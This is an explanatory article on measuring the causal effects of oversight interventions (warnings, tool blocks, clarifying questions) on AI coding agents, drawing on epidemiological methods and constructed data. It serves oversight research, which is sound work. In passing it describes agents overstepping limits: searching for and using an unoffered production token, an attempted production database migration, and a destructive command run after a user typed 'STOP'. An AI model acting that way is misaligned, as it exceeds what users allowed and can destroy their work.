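# Measuring the causal effects of oversight interventions in multi-turn AI agent runs

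## Agent runs, oversight interventions and what a causal effect means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, edit files or send messages as well as answer questions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), about 80% of nearly a million sampled tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. An oversight intervention is a step that a person or a monitoring program takes while the agent is working: a warning, a tool restriction, a review of a proposed action or a clarifying question.

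The causal effect of an oversight intervention is the difference between how the agent's run ends when the overseer intervenes and how the same run would have ended otherwise. Only one of these endings ever happens, which is the basic difficulty of all causal inference. Agent runs add another difficulty because each intervention changes what the agent reads and does next, and therefore whether the overseer will have a reason to intervene again. Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago when studying drug treatments that doctors adjust from month to month, and researchers who study agents have borrowed many of their methods.

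### The agent loop

A run, also called a trajectory or episode, is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first prompt to termination. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a context from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as executing a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next. Nothing drops out until the context grows so long that the harness has to summarise it, so a sentence that an overseer inserts early in a run is normally still there many steps later.

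Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. The start of this example follows a sample run in Anthropic's developer documentation, and the problem that comes later is from an incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The connection between the two is invented.

1. The agent runs the tests. The output shows three failures.
2. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again. Two now pass. The third has to contact a staging server, which returns an authentication error because the access token has expired.
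3. The agent proposes a command that searches environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

If nobody intervenes, the search finds a token for the production server, and the agent next proposes running the third test with it. The developer never offered that token, so we count using it as the unsafe action. Anthropic's monitor is stricter and blocks the search itself, but we draw the line one step later so that an intervention has something to prevent. An agent could do all this without malice. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its internal log, which include an attempted migration against a production database, to models taking more initiative than the user intended.

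A decision point is a moment in a run when the overseer could intervene. In the example, there is one before every command the agent runs, and the third comes just before the token search.

### What a warning, a restriction and a question each change

A warning is text that the overseer adds to the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a probe that scans tool results for planted instructions and attaches a caution before the agent receives the result. In the example, the monitor might add a note that tokens in configuration files may belong to other tasks. The search still runs, and the tools and server are unchanged. Because the warning changes only the model's input, it can work only through the model's response to it.

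With a tool restriction, the harness refuses the command, so no production token enters the context, regardless of how the model would have responded to advice. But the refusal also changes the context. In Claude Code, it comes back as a tool result that includes the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. Bolin explains that the Codex harness similarly appends a message describing the new permissions when they change mid-conversation. Because restrictions of this kind include a warning, an experimenter who finds that one helped does not yet know whether the block or the message caused the improvement. Restrictions can also cut a run short. Anthropic's system hands over to a human after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and ends the process if no human is available.

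To use a clarifying question, the overseer pauses the run and asks the developer which credentials the tests may use. The answer adds information that was not in the context. It may include a fresh token, in which case the agent has no reason to search for one. How much answers help depends on what was unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified tasks, estimates that when the goal is unclear, receiving the requested information would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points. When a constraint is unclear, completion would change by only 1.2 points, and compliance with the constraints would rise by 4.5 points. These estimates come from matched results on fully specified tasks, but they suggest that questions help agents complete tasks more than they help them comply with constraints.

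Agents also ask questions unprompted. Anthropic found that in 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped itself, it was asking for missing credentials or access. These stops are the agent's own behaviour, since a stop counts as an oversight intervention only when the overseer imposes it.

### Notation

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, set out symbols for agent runs that suit the general problem.

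| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | The task | "Fix the failing tests" |
| $t$ | The number of the decision point | $t = 3$ at the token search |
| $L_t$ | Features observed at decision point $t$, including the proposed action | The authentication error and the proposed search |
| $A_t$ | 1 if the overseer intervenes at $t$, otherwise 0 | $A_3 = 1$ if the monitor warns |
| $H_t$ | The history: $(X, L_1, A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, L_t)$ | Everything up to and including the proposed search |
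| $Y$ | The final outcome: 1 if an unsafe action occurs by the end, otherwise 0 | $Y = 1$ if the agent uses the production token |
| $U$ | State that affects the run but is missing from the record | Whatever inclines the model towards improvising |

Three details of this table matter later. The history stops just before the intervention, because anything after $A_t$ might be a result of it. The number of decision points is not fixed in advance, since a warning can send the agent on a detour or bring the run to an early close. And because $Y = 1$ is the bad outcome, a helpful intervention has a negative effect. (In two of their three experiments Sawarni and colleagues score success or task quality, so there the good sign is positive.)

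Real agent logs leave out information that belongs in $U$. Codex, for instance, stores a readable summary of the model's reasoning next to an encrypted version of the content, so an analyst with the log can read only the summary. The log may also omit the state of an outside server.

### Potential outcomes, intervention rules and continuation

A potential outcome is the outcome a run would have had under a stated intervention or intervention rule. An intervention rule, $\pi$, specifies whether to intervene after each history $h$, with $\pi(h) = 1$ for yes and $\pi(h) = 0$ for no. Statisticians call such a rule a regime or policy. "Warn before every command" and "never warn" are static rules, meaning that they don't depend on what happens in the run. "Warn when the proposed command touches credentials" is dynamic. A rule may also be random, such as warning with probability one half at each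 decision point. $Y(\pi)$ is the outcome of a run that follows $\pi$ from start to finish.

"The effect of warning" has no single meaning when there are several chances to warn. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates this with HIV treatment. If a doctor can treat or not treat in each month, the number of possible schedules doubles with every month, and dynamic rules such as "start treatment once the patient's immune-cell count falls" add more options. Any two of these schedules or rules define a causal effect, so someone must specify which two to compare before there is a definite effect to estimate.

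The same gap opens when the interest lies in one warning at one decision point. Fix the history up to the token search, and set $A_3$ to 1 or to 0. What does the overseer do at the fourth decision point, and the fifth? The continuation is the rule assumed to govern those later interventions. Sawarni and colleagues write $Y_t(a;\pi)$ for the outcome when the history up to $t$ is as it was, the overseer's choice at $t$ is $a$, and rule $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The effect of the single intervention, which they call a blip, is then

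$$b(h;\pi) = E[\,Y_t(1;\pi) - Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h\,].$$

$E$ denotes an average over runs that have reached history $h$. We need an average because language models usually sample their output, so runs with identical histories can still end differently.

The continuation alone can determine how large a warning's effect is. Suppose that from the fourth decision point on, the harness will refuse any command that uses a token the developer did not supply. The agent then cannot use the production token whether or not the monitor warned it at the third, so the warning's effect on $Y$ is exactly zero. If nobody will intervene again after the warning, it is the last obstacle and its effect may be large, even though the model, the history and the wording of the warning are the same. A published effect of the warning is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the continuation.

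### Three questions that are easy to run together

*Will this run end badly?* This is a prediction question, so it does not involve comparing two courses of action. The quantity to estimate is $P(Y = 1 \mid H_t = h)$, the share of runs with history $h$ that end in an unsafe action under whatever oversight is in force.

The effect of a warning on the outcome of one particular run is the difference between $Y_t(1;\pi)$ and $Y_t(0;\pi)$, but we only ever observe one of the two. Data can support an estimate of the blip, which is the average difference across runs with the same history. The blip can be small where the risk is high. For example, if the agent has already put the production token into a script that will run on a timer, the run is very likely to end badly and a warning now may not change that. A warning may help far more in a run at moderate risk, if the model would heed it.

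To test whether a rule for warning would lower the rate of unsafe actions, we compare averages over whole runs, $E[Y(\pi)] - E[Y(\pi_0)]$, where $\pi$ is the warning rule and $\pi_0$ is the rule of never intervening. Sawarni and colleagues note that adding up blips does not generally give this difference, because a rule that warns early changes which histories the agent later reaches.

Evidence about one of these is often mistaken for evidence about another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. These figures measure how often each kind of reviewer intervenes, so they are evidence about $A$. They don't show the effect on $Y$, because a blocked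 agent may give up or may reach the same result by another route.

The second case does concern outcomes. Among recorded sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier was optional at the time, so users or their administrators had chosen which sessions ran under it. People who opt in may set different tasks from people who don't. The classifier might well have caused the gap, but the two percentages alone are not enough to establish that.

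### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first causes the second. *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the standard definitions of three positions a variable can occupy in such a diagram, and all three occur in the login run.

A confounder causes both the intervention and the outcome. The authentication error is a confounder because it leads to the token search that prompts the monitor to warn, and it also makes an unsafe ending more likely whether or not the monitor warns. Human overseers also intervene in response to problems. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code tend to let it work and step in when something goes wrong, so their interventions cluster in runs that already had problems.

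A mediator is a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn affects the outcome. The agent's next proposal can be one. After the warning, the agent might propose asking the developer for a new token instead of using the one from production, which changes how the run ends. If an analyst compares warned and unwarned runs only where the next proposal was the same, the comparison excludes the effect the warning has by changing that proposal.

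A collider is a variable that two others cause. Suppose the developer's company puts a run into a review queue if the monitor warned at any point or if an unsafe action occurred. Every run in the queue without a warning will then contain an unsafe action, because it would not have been included otherwise. If an analyst studies only the queue, warnings will seem to prevent unsafe actions even if they have no effect on the model. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions could have a milder form of this problem if the type of oversight affects what the pipeline flags.

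When a run has several decision points, the same variable can have two causal roles. For example, the agent's proposal at the fourth decision point is a mediator for the warning at the third and a confounder for a warning at the fourth. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes this double role for medical treatments that vary over time. Statisticians call it treatment-confounder feedback, and the usual forms of statistical adjustment fail when it is present.

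### Four ways to look for the answer

Researchers who compare whole runs randomly assign each run to an intervention rule and count the unsafe endings under each rule. Those who analyse logs of ordinary operation correct for the overseer's choices with g-methods, a family of estimators that James Robins developed for repeated treatments. Branching means restoring a run to a saved state and continuing it both with and without the intervention. Randomising at decision points means deciding at random whether to intervene at each opportunity, so a single run contributes several small experiments. These approaches have different requirements (a restorable environment, a complete record, permission to withhold a warning at random), and they do not all estimate the same effect. Sawarni and colleagues, who randomise at decision points, argue that neither recorded benchmark runs nor whole-run trials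 fully establish the effect of intervening at a given moment. However, a team choosing between two complete oversight systems may have little use for the effect of a single warning.

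## Why simple comparisons of recorded runs mislead

Most teams that run agents already keep logs, so the easiest way to estimate a warning's effect is to compare logged runs that received the warning with those that did not. This comparison can get the size of the effect wrong, and sometimes the sign. The usual fix is to compare only runs in which the agent behaved alike before the warning, but this can also fail when a run contains several warnings. Nobody knows the true effect in real logs, so we use a constructed example to show how far off either estimate can be.

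### A constructed example with a known answer

This example uses invented numbers for 10,000 hypothetical runs of tasks like the login repair, each with two decision points. At the first, the monitor warns the agent in a randomly chosen half of the runs that any credentials it finds may belong to other tasks ($A_1 = 1$). The agent then either opens a credentials file ($L = 1$) or doesn't ($L = 0$). At the second decision point, the monitor gives the warning ($A_2 = 1$) with probability 0.8 if the agent opened the file and 0.2 if it didn't. The run counts as unsafe ($Y = 1$) if the agent goes on to use a credential that nobody gave it.

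In half of the runs the agent has misread the task, for instance by taking "fix the tests" to cover getting into the server by any available means. The log has no trace of this, so the misreading is the $U$ of the notation table. Two rules produce the data:

- The agent opens the file with probability $0.4 + 0.4U - 0.2A_1$.
- The run ends unsafely with probability $0.1 + 0.4U + 0.2L - 0.1A_2$.

The analyst sees only this:

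| First warning ($A_1$) | Opens file ($L$) | Second warning ($A_2$) | Runs | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 1,120 | 46.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 600 | 340 | 56.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 320 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,600 | 800 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 400 | 240 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 600 | 80 | 13.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 560 | 23.3% |

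If the monitor always warned, the agent would open the file in 40% of runs, and the average risk would be $0.1 + 0.4(0.5) + 0.2(0.4) - 0.1 = 0.28$. If it never warned, the agent would open the file in 60% of runs, and the average risk would be $0.1 + 0.4(0.5) + 0.2(0.6) = 0.42$. The true effect of always rather than never warning is therefore −14 percentage points. The second warning accounts for ten of those points, and the first accounts for the other four, only by making the agent less likely to open the file. An analyst who has the table but neither $U$ nor the two rules can still recover this effect with g-methods, which later sections explain.

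### Comparing warned runs with unwarned ones

Of the 2,200 runs with two warnings, 880 (40%) are unsafe, compared with 660 (30%) of the 2,200 runs with no warning. The warnings therefore appear to increase the share of unsafe runs by 10 percentage points, and a team that believed this might switch the monitor off. Doing so would raise the share of unsafe runs from 35%, the average over the whole table, to 42%.

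The two groups already differed in risk before the second warning. The agent had opened the credentials file in 73% of the runs with two warnings and in 27% of those with none. Opening the file is dangerous in itself, and it is also more common when the agent has misread the task. The monitor responds when the agent opens the file, so its second warning goes mostly to runs that were already likely to end badly. If runs are compared only by whether they received the second warning, it appears to raise the risk by 11.6 percentage points (40.8% against 29.2%), although it lowers the risk by 10 points in every row of the table.

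The monitor gave the first warning in randomly chosen runs, so a plain comparison correctly estimates its effect. Runs with the warning are unsafe 33.6% of the time and runs without it 36.4%, a difference of −2.8 points. The effect is smaller than the −4 above because the first warning keeps some agents away from the file, which makes the second warning rarer (44% of runs instead of 56%) and offsets 1.2 points of the reduction. The −2.8 is therefore a narrower result than the −4, since it is the effect of the first warning when the monitor continues as it did in these runs.

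Real records have the same problem when interventions respond to trouble. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, includes a manual inspection of the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. In one of the most common types of failure, users interrupted and ended the session before the agent could deliver anything. Some of those users had probably seen that the session was already failing, so interrupting may look like a cause of failure when it was a response to it. A session that a user stops early is also likely to be rated poorly because it produced little, even if the interruption prevented damage.

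### Holding the agent's behaviour fixed

An analyst who notices the confounding will usually try to compare similar runs. Among runs in which the agent opened the file, 50.0% of those with two warnings are unsafe, compared with 56.7% of those with none. Among runs in which the agent did not open it, the figures are 13.3% and 20.0%. The unsafe rate is 6.7 points lower with two warnings in both groups, so the warnings now look helpful, but this difference is less than half their true effect.

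The estimate for the first warning is worse because it has the wrong sign. The first warning lowers the risk by 4 points, and the monitor gave it at random. But when we compare runs that match on both the file and the second warning, such as the 50.0% and 46.7% in the table, the first warning appears to raise the risk by 3.3 points. The other three matched pairs show the same difference.

Part of the error arises because holding the file fixed blocks the first warning's entire effect, since the file is its only mediator. That alone would shrink the estimate from −14 to −10. Benkeser, Carone and Kessler (2018), in *Modern Statistical Learning Methods for Observational Biomedical Data*, work through a case in which blocking is the only problem. The first treatment raises an intermediate measurement by one unit, and each unit raises the outcome by two, so the treatment's effect is 2. A regression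 that includes the measurement gives an estimate of 0. For both treatments together, the regression gives 1, while the true effect is 3.

The remaining 3.3 points arise because opening the file is a collider, meaning that both the first warning and misreading the task affect it. Among agents that open the file, 67% have misread the task if there was no first warning and 75% if there was one, because the warning deters a larger proportion of the agents that understood the task. Among agents that leave the file alone, the figures are 25% and 33%. The first warning is therefore associated with about 8 points more misreading within each group, even though the two are unrelated across all 10,000 runs. Since misreading adds 40 points to the risk, the first warning appears to add 3.3.

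The Oxford lecture notes *Time-varying confounding* explain that a regression that omits the intermediate variable is confounded, while one that includes it blocks a causal path. This problem comes from treatment-confounder feedback, in which the first warning influences the file and the file influences the second warning. If the first warning neither influenced the file nor shared an unrecorded cause with it, the file would still confound the second warning, but ordinary adjustment would correct for that.

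Simple comparisons can mislead even when the logs contain everything a correct analysis needs. *Causal Inference* gives a constructed example of a trial with 32,000 HIV patients, in which neither of two treatments affects anyone's outcome. Doctors assign both treatments at random, but the probability of receiving the second depends on a blood test taken between them. Patients treated twice still score an average of 13.3 points lower on a health measure than patients never treated. Splitting patients by blood test result leaves a difference of 8 points in both groups, so no average of the two could give the correct answer of zero. Matching and ordinary regression have the same defect, and a larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

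Some current oversight products create this loop on purpose. The coding-tool company Cursor uses a classifier that mainly reviews actions that need judgement in context, and it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool. The block therefore affects the agent's next proposal, which may in turn cause another block.

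### The same structure in medicine

James Robins took up this problem in 1982 after reading a paper by Ethel Gilbert on the healthy worker survivor effect (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*). Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, so the people with the longest exposure to a chemical are those who stayed well enough to keep working, and the chemical looks safer than it is. Robins proved that the standard survival analysis of the time could find an effect for an exposure that had none, whether or not the analyst adjusted for the workers' changing health. The same problem arises with smoking and emphysema, because smoking causes the disease, and the disease affects both future smoking and the risk of death.

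HIV treatment became the best-known case. Doctors used to wait to prescribe antiretroviral drugs until a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, fell below a threshold. According to *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, this practice ended in 2016. A low count also predicts death, so it confounds any comparison of treated and untreated patients. Treatment, in turn, raises the count. The CD4 count plays the same role as the credentials file in the constructed example, except that a low count signals danger.

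*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) measured how much this mattered for an early HIV drug. The study followed 2,178 HIV-positive men in the United States, of whom 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died.

| Analysis | Death rate on zidovudine relative to no zidovudine (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 (3.0–4.3) |
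| Adjusted for CD4 count and other features at the start of follow-up | 2.3 (1.9–2.8) |
| Weighted to account for CD4 count and other features as they changed | 0.7 (0.6–1.0) |

The middle row is probably the most relevant to people who study agents. Adjusting for the patients' condition at the start is like comparing runs of the same model on the same task, which many analysts would consider a careful design. This adjustment removed some of the confounding, but zidovudine still appeared to more than double the death rate. The drug appeared beneficial only in the analysis that accounted for changes in the patients' condition over time. That result assumes that the records included every important influence on both treatment and survival, which Hernán and colleagues say cannot be tested.

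The same loop occurs in medicine outside HIV treatment. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes it for methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. A patient's disability score influences both whether doctors prescribe the drug and how long the patient lives, and the drug lowers the score.

### Keeping only the runs in which the monitor fired

Teams often save or review only the runs that set off a warning. In the constructed data, 7,800 runs have at least one warning, and 4,960 of them (64%) end safely. Most of those 4,960 would probably have ended safely without a warning, because 58% of all runs would do so if the monitor never warned. A dashboard might still count all 4,960 as recoveries, and a team that saved only the runs with warnings could not work out the 58% from them.

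Comparisons within the saved runs are also misleading. The saved runs include every run with a first warning, but they include a run without one only if the second warning fired, which usually means that the agent had opened the credentials file. Among the saved runs, 33.6% of those with the first warning are unsafe, compared with 41.4% of those without it. The first warning therefore seems to lower the risk by 7.8 points, almost three times the 2.8 points found in the full data, although another careless analysis can make the same warning look harmful.

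Clinical studies have this problem when researchers use later information to decide whom to include. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* gives the example of a study that compared single knee replacement with replacement of both knees in separate operations, and included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. The result is biased if the type of operation affects whether patients supply these data and some other factor affects both whether they supply them and how well they recover.

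Studies of flagged runs can still help show how interventions fail. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system that corrects coding agents mid-task, sorts corrected runs into those that recovered and those that did not. In a sample of the runs that did not recover, the agent ignored the correction in 37% and ended the task too early in 22%. Developers can act on these findings, but the number of recoveries is harder to use because an agent that makes a bad tool call will sometimes notice the error message and fix the call without help.

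Selecting runs by how they ended misleads even more. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 episodes from publicly reported incidents with coding agents. Interventions by people fully contained the problem in 6 episodes, partly contained it in 8, and failed in 8. In the rest, nobody tried to intervene or the result is unknown. The failure rate of about a third doesn't generalize to all interventions, because someone who stops an agent in time has no incident to report. Nobody in these reports noticed the problem before the harmful action began. The reports can still show how interventions go wrong. One user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a destructive command to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work.

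The constructed data show how little can be learned from failures alone. Of the 3,500 unsafe runs, 81% had at least one warning, which could make the monitor look ineffective, but warnings were almost as common across all 10,000 runs, at 78%.

### Crediting a warning with the steps before it

So far, the unsafe action could happen only at the end of a run. When it can happen at any point, timing causes a further error. In another constructed set of 1,000 runs, the warning has no effect. In the first half of the task, 200 runs turn unsafe and stop. At the midpoint, the monitor warns 400 of the remaining 800, chosen at random. In the second half, 80 of the 400 warned runs turn unsafe, and so do 80 of the 400 unwarned runs.

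An analyst who groups the logged runs by whether they ever had a warning will find that 80 of 400 warned runs were unsafe (20%), compared with 280 of 600 unwarned runs (47%). This makes a warning that has no effect seem to cut the risk by more than half. A run had to stay safe until the midpoint to receive the warning, so all 200 early failures count against the unwarned group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients in the treated group cannot have died before treatment. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* describes it in cancer research, where patients who die while waiting for a treatment are counted as untreated, which inflates that group's deaths.

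Counting warnings has the same flaw. A run with six warnings must have lasted long enough to receive six. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026), a study of breast cancer treatment, expresses the problem as an equation. Let $T$ be the time until the bad event, $D$ the length of treatment that a patient actually received, $T^{(d)}$ the time until the event if the patient followed a plan of treatment lasting $d$, and $\tau$ the end of the study period. Then, if no patients drop out,

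$$E[\min(T,\tau) \mid D = d] = E[\min(T^{(d)},\tau) \mid T^{(d)} > d].$$

The right-hand side averages over only the patients who would reach $d$ without the event, but the effect of a planned duration requires the average over all patients.

Discarding the safe stretch isn't enough to fix this. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains why, using the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Suppose a study counts winners' years from the prize and other scientists' years from the publication of comparable work. The winners no longer get credit for the years in between, but they still had to live long enough to win. In the 1,000 runs, starting the clock at the warning for warned runs and at the first step for the rest would leave the figures at 20% and 47%. *Estimating Treatment Effects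 in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026) also criticises treating immortal time as only misclassified time.

Starting both groups at the midpoint works in this example, giving 80 of 400 in each group. It works because the monitor chose at random among the runs that reached the midpoint, and no earlier warning had affected which runs reached it. If an earlier warning had kept some runs going, the runs that reached the midpoint with that warning would differ in other ways from those that reached it without the warning, and the collider problem would return.

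Runs that have not yet failed are a selected group, even without earlier warnings. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant risk of failure. A standard survival curve fitted to the results had a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 indicates constant risk and lower values indicate falling risk. The risk seemed to fall because runs on hard tasks tended to fail early, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks. A monitor that tends to warn late will therefore warn many runs that were likely to finish safely anyway.

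Yang and colleagues recommend that a study determine eligibility, assign treatment and start follow-up at the same moment. This alignment takes some reconstruction with logged runs, but an experimenter gets it automatically by assigning each run to an intervention rule before its first step.

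## The case for comparing whole runs with and without the intervention

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigned the runs in the constructed example before they started, giving 5,000 runs warnings at both decision points and the other 5,000 no warnings. We would expect about 1,400 warned runs and 2,100 unwarned runs to end unsafely, which gives the true effect of −14 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the credentials file or the agent's misreading of the task. Agents that misread the task will be about equally common in both arms, because the runs were randomly assigned before any agent had read anything.

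This design doesn't require a model of why the monitor fires or how the agent reacts. If a warning sends the agent on a detour, sets off three more warnings or makes it give up, the final count includes the consequences. A company can also use the count to decide whether to keep a monitor. If half the runs had the monitor from the constructed example and half had none, the unsafe rates would be about 35% with it and 42% without. The analyst has to keep every run in its assigned arm, including those in which the monitor never fired, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem.

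### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it gave a randomly chosen example from a failing run a higher risk score than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

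When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the software intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Append let the action stand and added a message that it might lead to failure. The researchers tested each method with raw and with recalibrated critic scores, and compared these four variants with a baseline that had no critic. Each run allowed at most three interventions.

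Three agents attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA (which requires facts from several documents), 30 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, with two or three repeats. The outcome is task success, so here a positive change is an improvement.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Change under best variant (points) | Change under worst variant (points) |
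|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

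The large losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are much bigger than the noise. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A Qwen-3-8B run shows how this can happen. The agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2* and had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened. The agent started searching instead, which triggered another intervention, and it ran out of steps before it answered. Comparing whole runs counts this as a failure, even though a study of single steps might score each intervention as a small delay.

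The gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld is less secure. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 but treat the result as directional, because their study could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. The gain also comes from the best of four variants. If the p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold set by their correction for four comparisons.

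### Recoveries, disruptions and the threshold

To explain why the same critic helped in one place and hurt in another, Vasudev and colleagues paired each baseline run with a run of the same task under the critic. A pair is a recovery if the baseline run failed and the other succeeded, and a disruption if the baseline run succeeded and the other failed. Let $p$ be the share of baseline runs that fail, $r$ the share of those failures that become recoveries, and $d$ the share of baseline successes that become disruptions. Out of $N$ pairs there are then $prN$ recoveries and $(1-p)dN$ disruptions. Every other pair ends the same way twice, so

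$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The change is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(r+d) > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

They recommend estimating these three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and deploying the critic only if $p$ is comfortably above the threshold. In their 50-task ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, $p$ was about 89%, $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold was $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, so intervening was justified under the rule. Using the more exact baseline success rate of 10.7%, the formula gives $0.893 \times 0.12 - 0.107 \times 0.56 = 0.047$, a gain of 4.7 points.

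The formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts, so its agreement with the pilot's observed gain of 4.7 points doesn't test it. Clearing the threshold means that recoveries outnumbered disruptions, which is the same as the success rate going up. The test is whether the gain carries over to more tasks. The gain was still positive across all 202 tasks, where rollback raised success by 2.1 points with raw scores and 1.1 points with recalibrated ones.

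The pilot was still weak evidence. Its percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs (50 tasks, three repeats each), including 16 recoveries and nine disruptions. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, 16 or more of those 25 pairs would be recoveries about 11% of the time.

### An intervention that does nothing

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and the intervention is a blank message with no effect. We run 100 tasks, once without the message and once with it. On average, 25 tasks fail both times, 25 succeed both times, 25 go from failure to success, and 25 go from success to failure. The blank message appears to have recovered half of the failures and disrupted half of the successes.

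The formula gives the correct net effect. If the agent succeeds with probability $q$, a message that does nothing has $r = q$ and $d = 1-q$. The threshold is then $1-q$, which equals the failure rate $p$, so the formula gives a change of zero. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because chance flips are equally common in both directions. But $r$ and $d$ themselves mix the effect of the intervention with the agent's ordinary inconsistency.

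We therefore can't tell from the ALFWorld pilot's rates alone how much of its 56% disruption rate the critic caused. An agent with a 10.7% chance of success on every task would fail on 89% of its earlier successes if we simply ran them again. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true repeat figure would be lower. Applying $r$ and $d$ to tasks with a different failure rate is also risky, because both will shift even if the critic does nothing.

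Agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software repairs, repeating each configuration ten times. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between repeats. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed results. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation.

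*CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes comparisons that are, by design, close to testing a blank message. The system ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and its developers removed components that run after the ranking and so cannot change it. In one such comparison, the top diagnosis still changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, for 57 of 624 patients, because the rerun sampled the ranking model again.

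Running the baseline twice shows how much results vary by chance. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that always picking the better of two completed runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If both are baseline runs, they must disagree on about 22% of the questions, half in each direction. An appendix analysis puts the gain at only 5.3 points, which implies about 5% in each direction. Chance alone would therefore produce between 5 and 11 "disruptions" per 100 questions. In the one set of 100 pairs that the researchers break down, they count 11 disruptions and seven recoveries. The net loss of four questions is a fair estimate for that set, but chance could account for between about half and all of the 11 disruptions.

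The published counts also conflict with the success rates. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, the counts for GLM-4.7 are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions among 323 baseline runs. By the formula, its success rate should have risen by 14 points, but it did not rise under any variant on either benchmark. The success rates in each arm are safer to use.

Recovery rates are even harder to interpret without a control arm. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that inspects a web application after a coding agent fails its tests and sends the agent a diagnosis. The agent recovered 57.6% of the failed tasks it retried with this diagnosis, compared with 45.1% when it retried with only the test errors on the same kinds of project. Most of the recoveries would therefore probably have happened without the diagnosis.

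### Why two success rates can't show who was rescued

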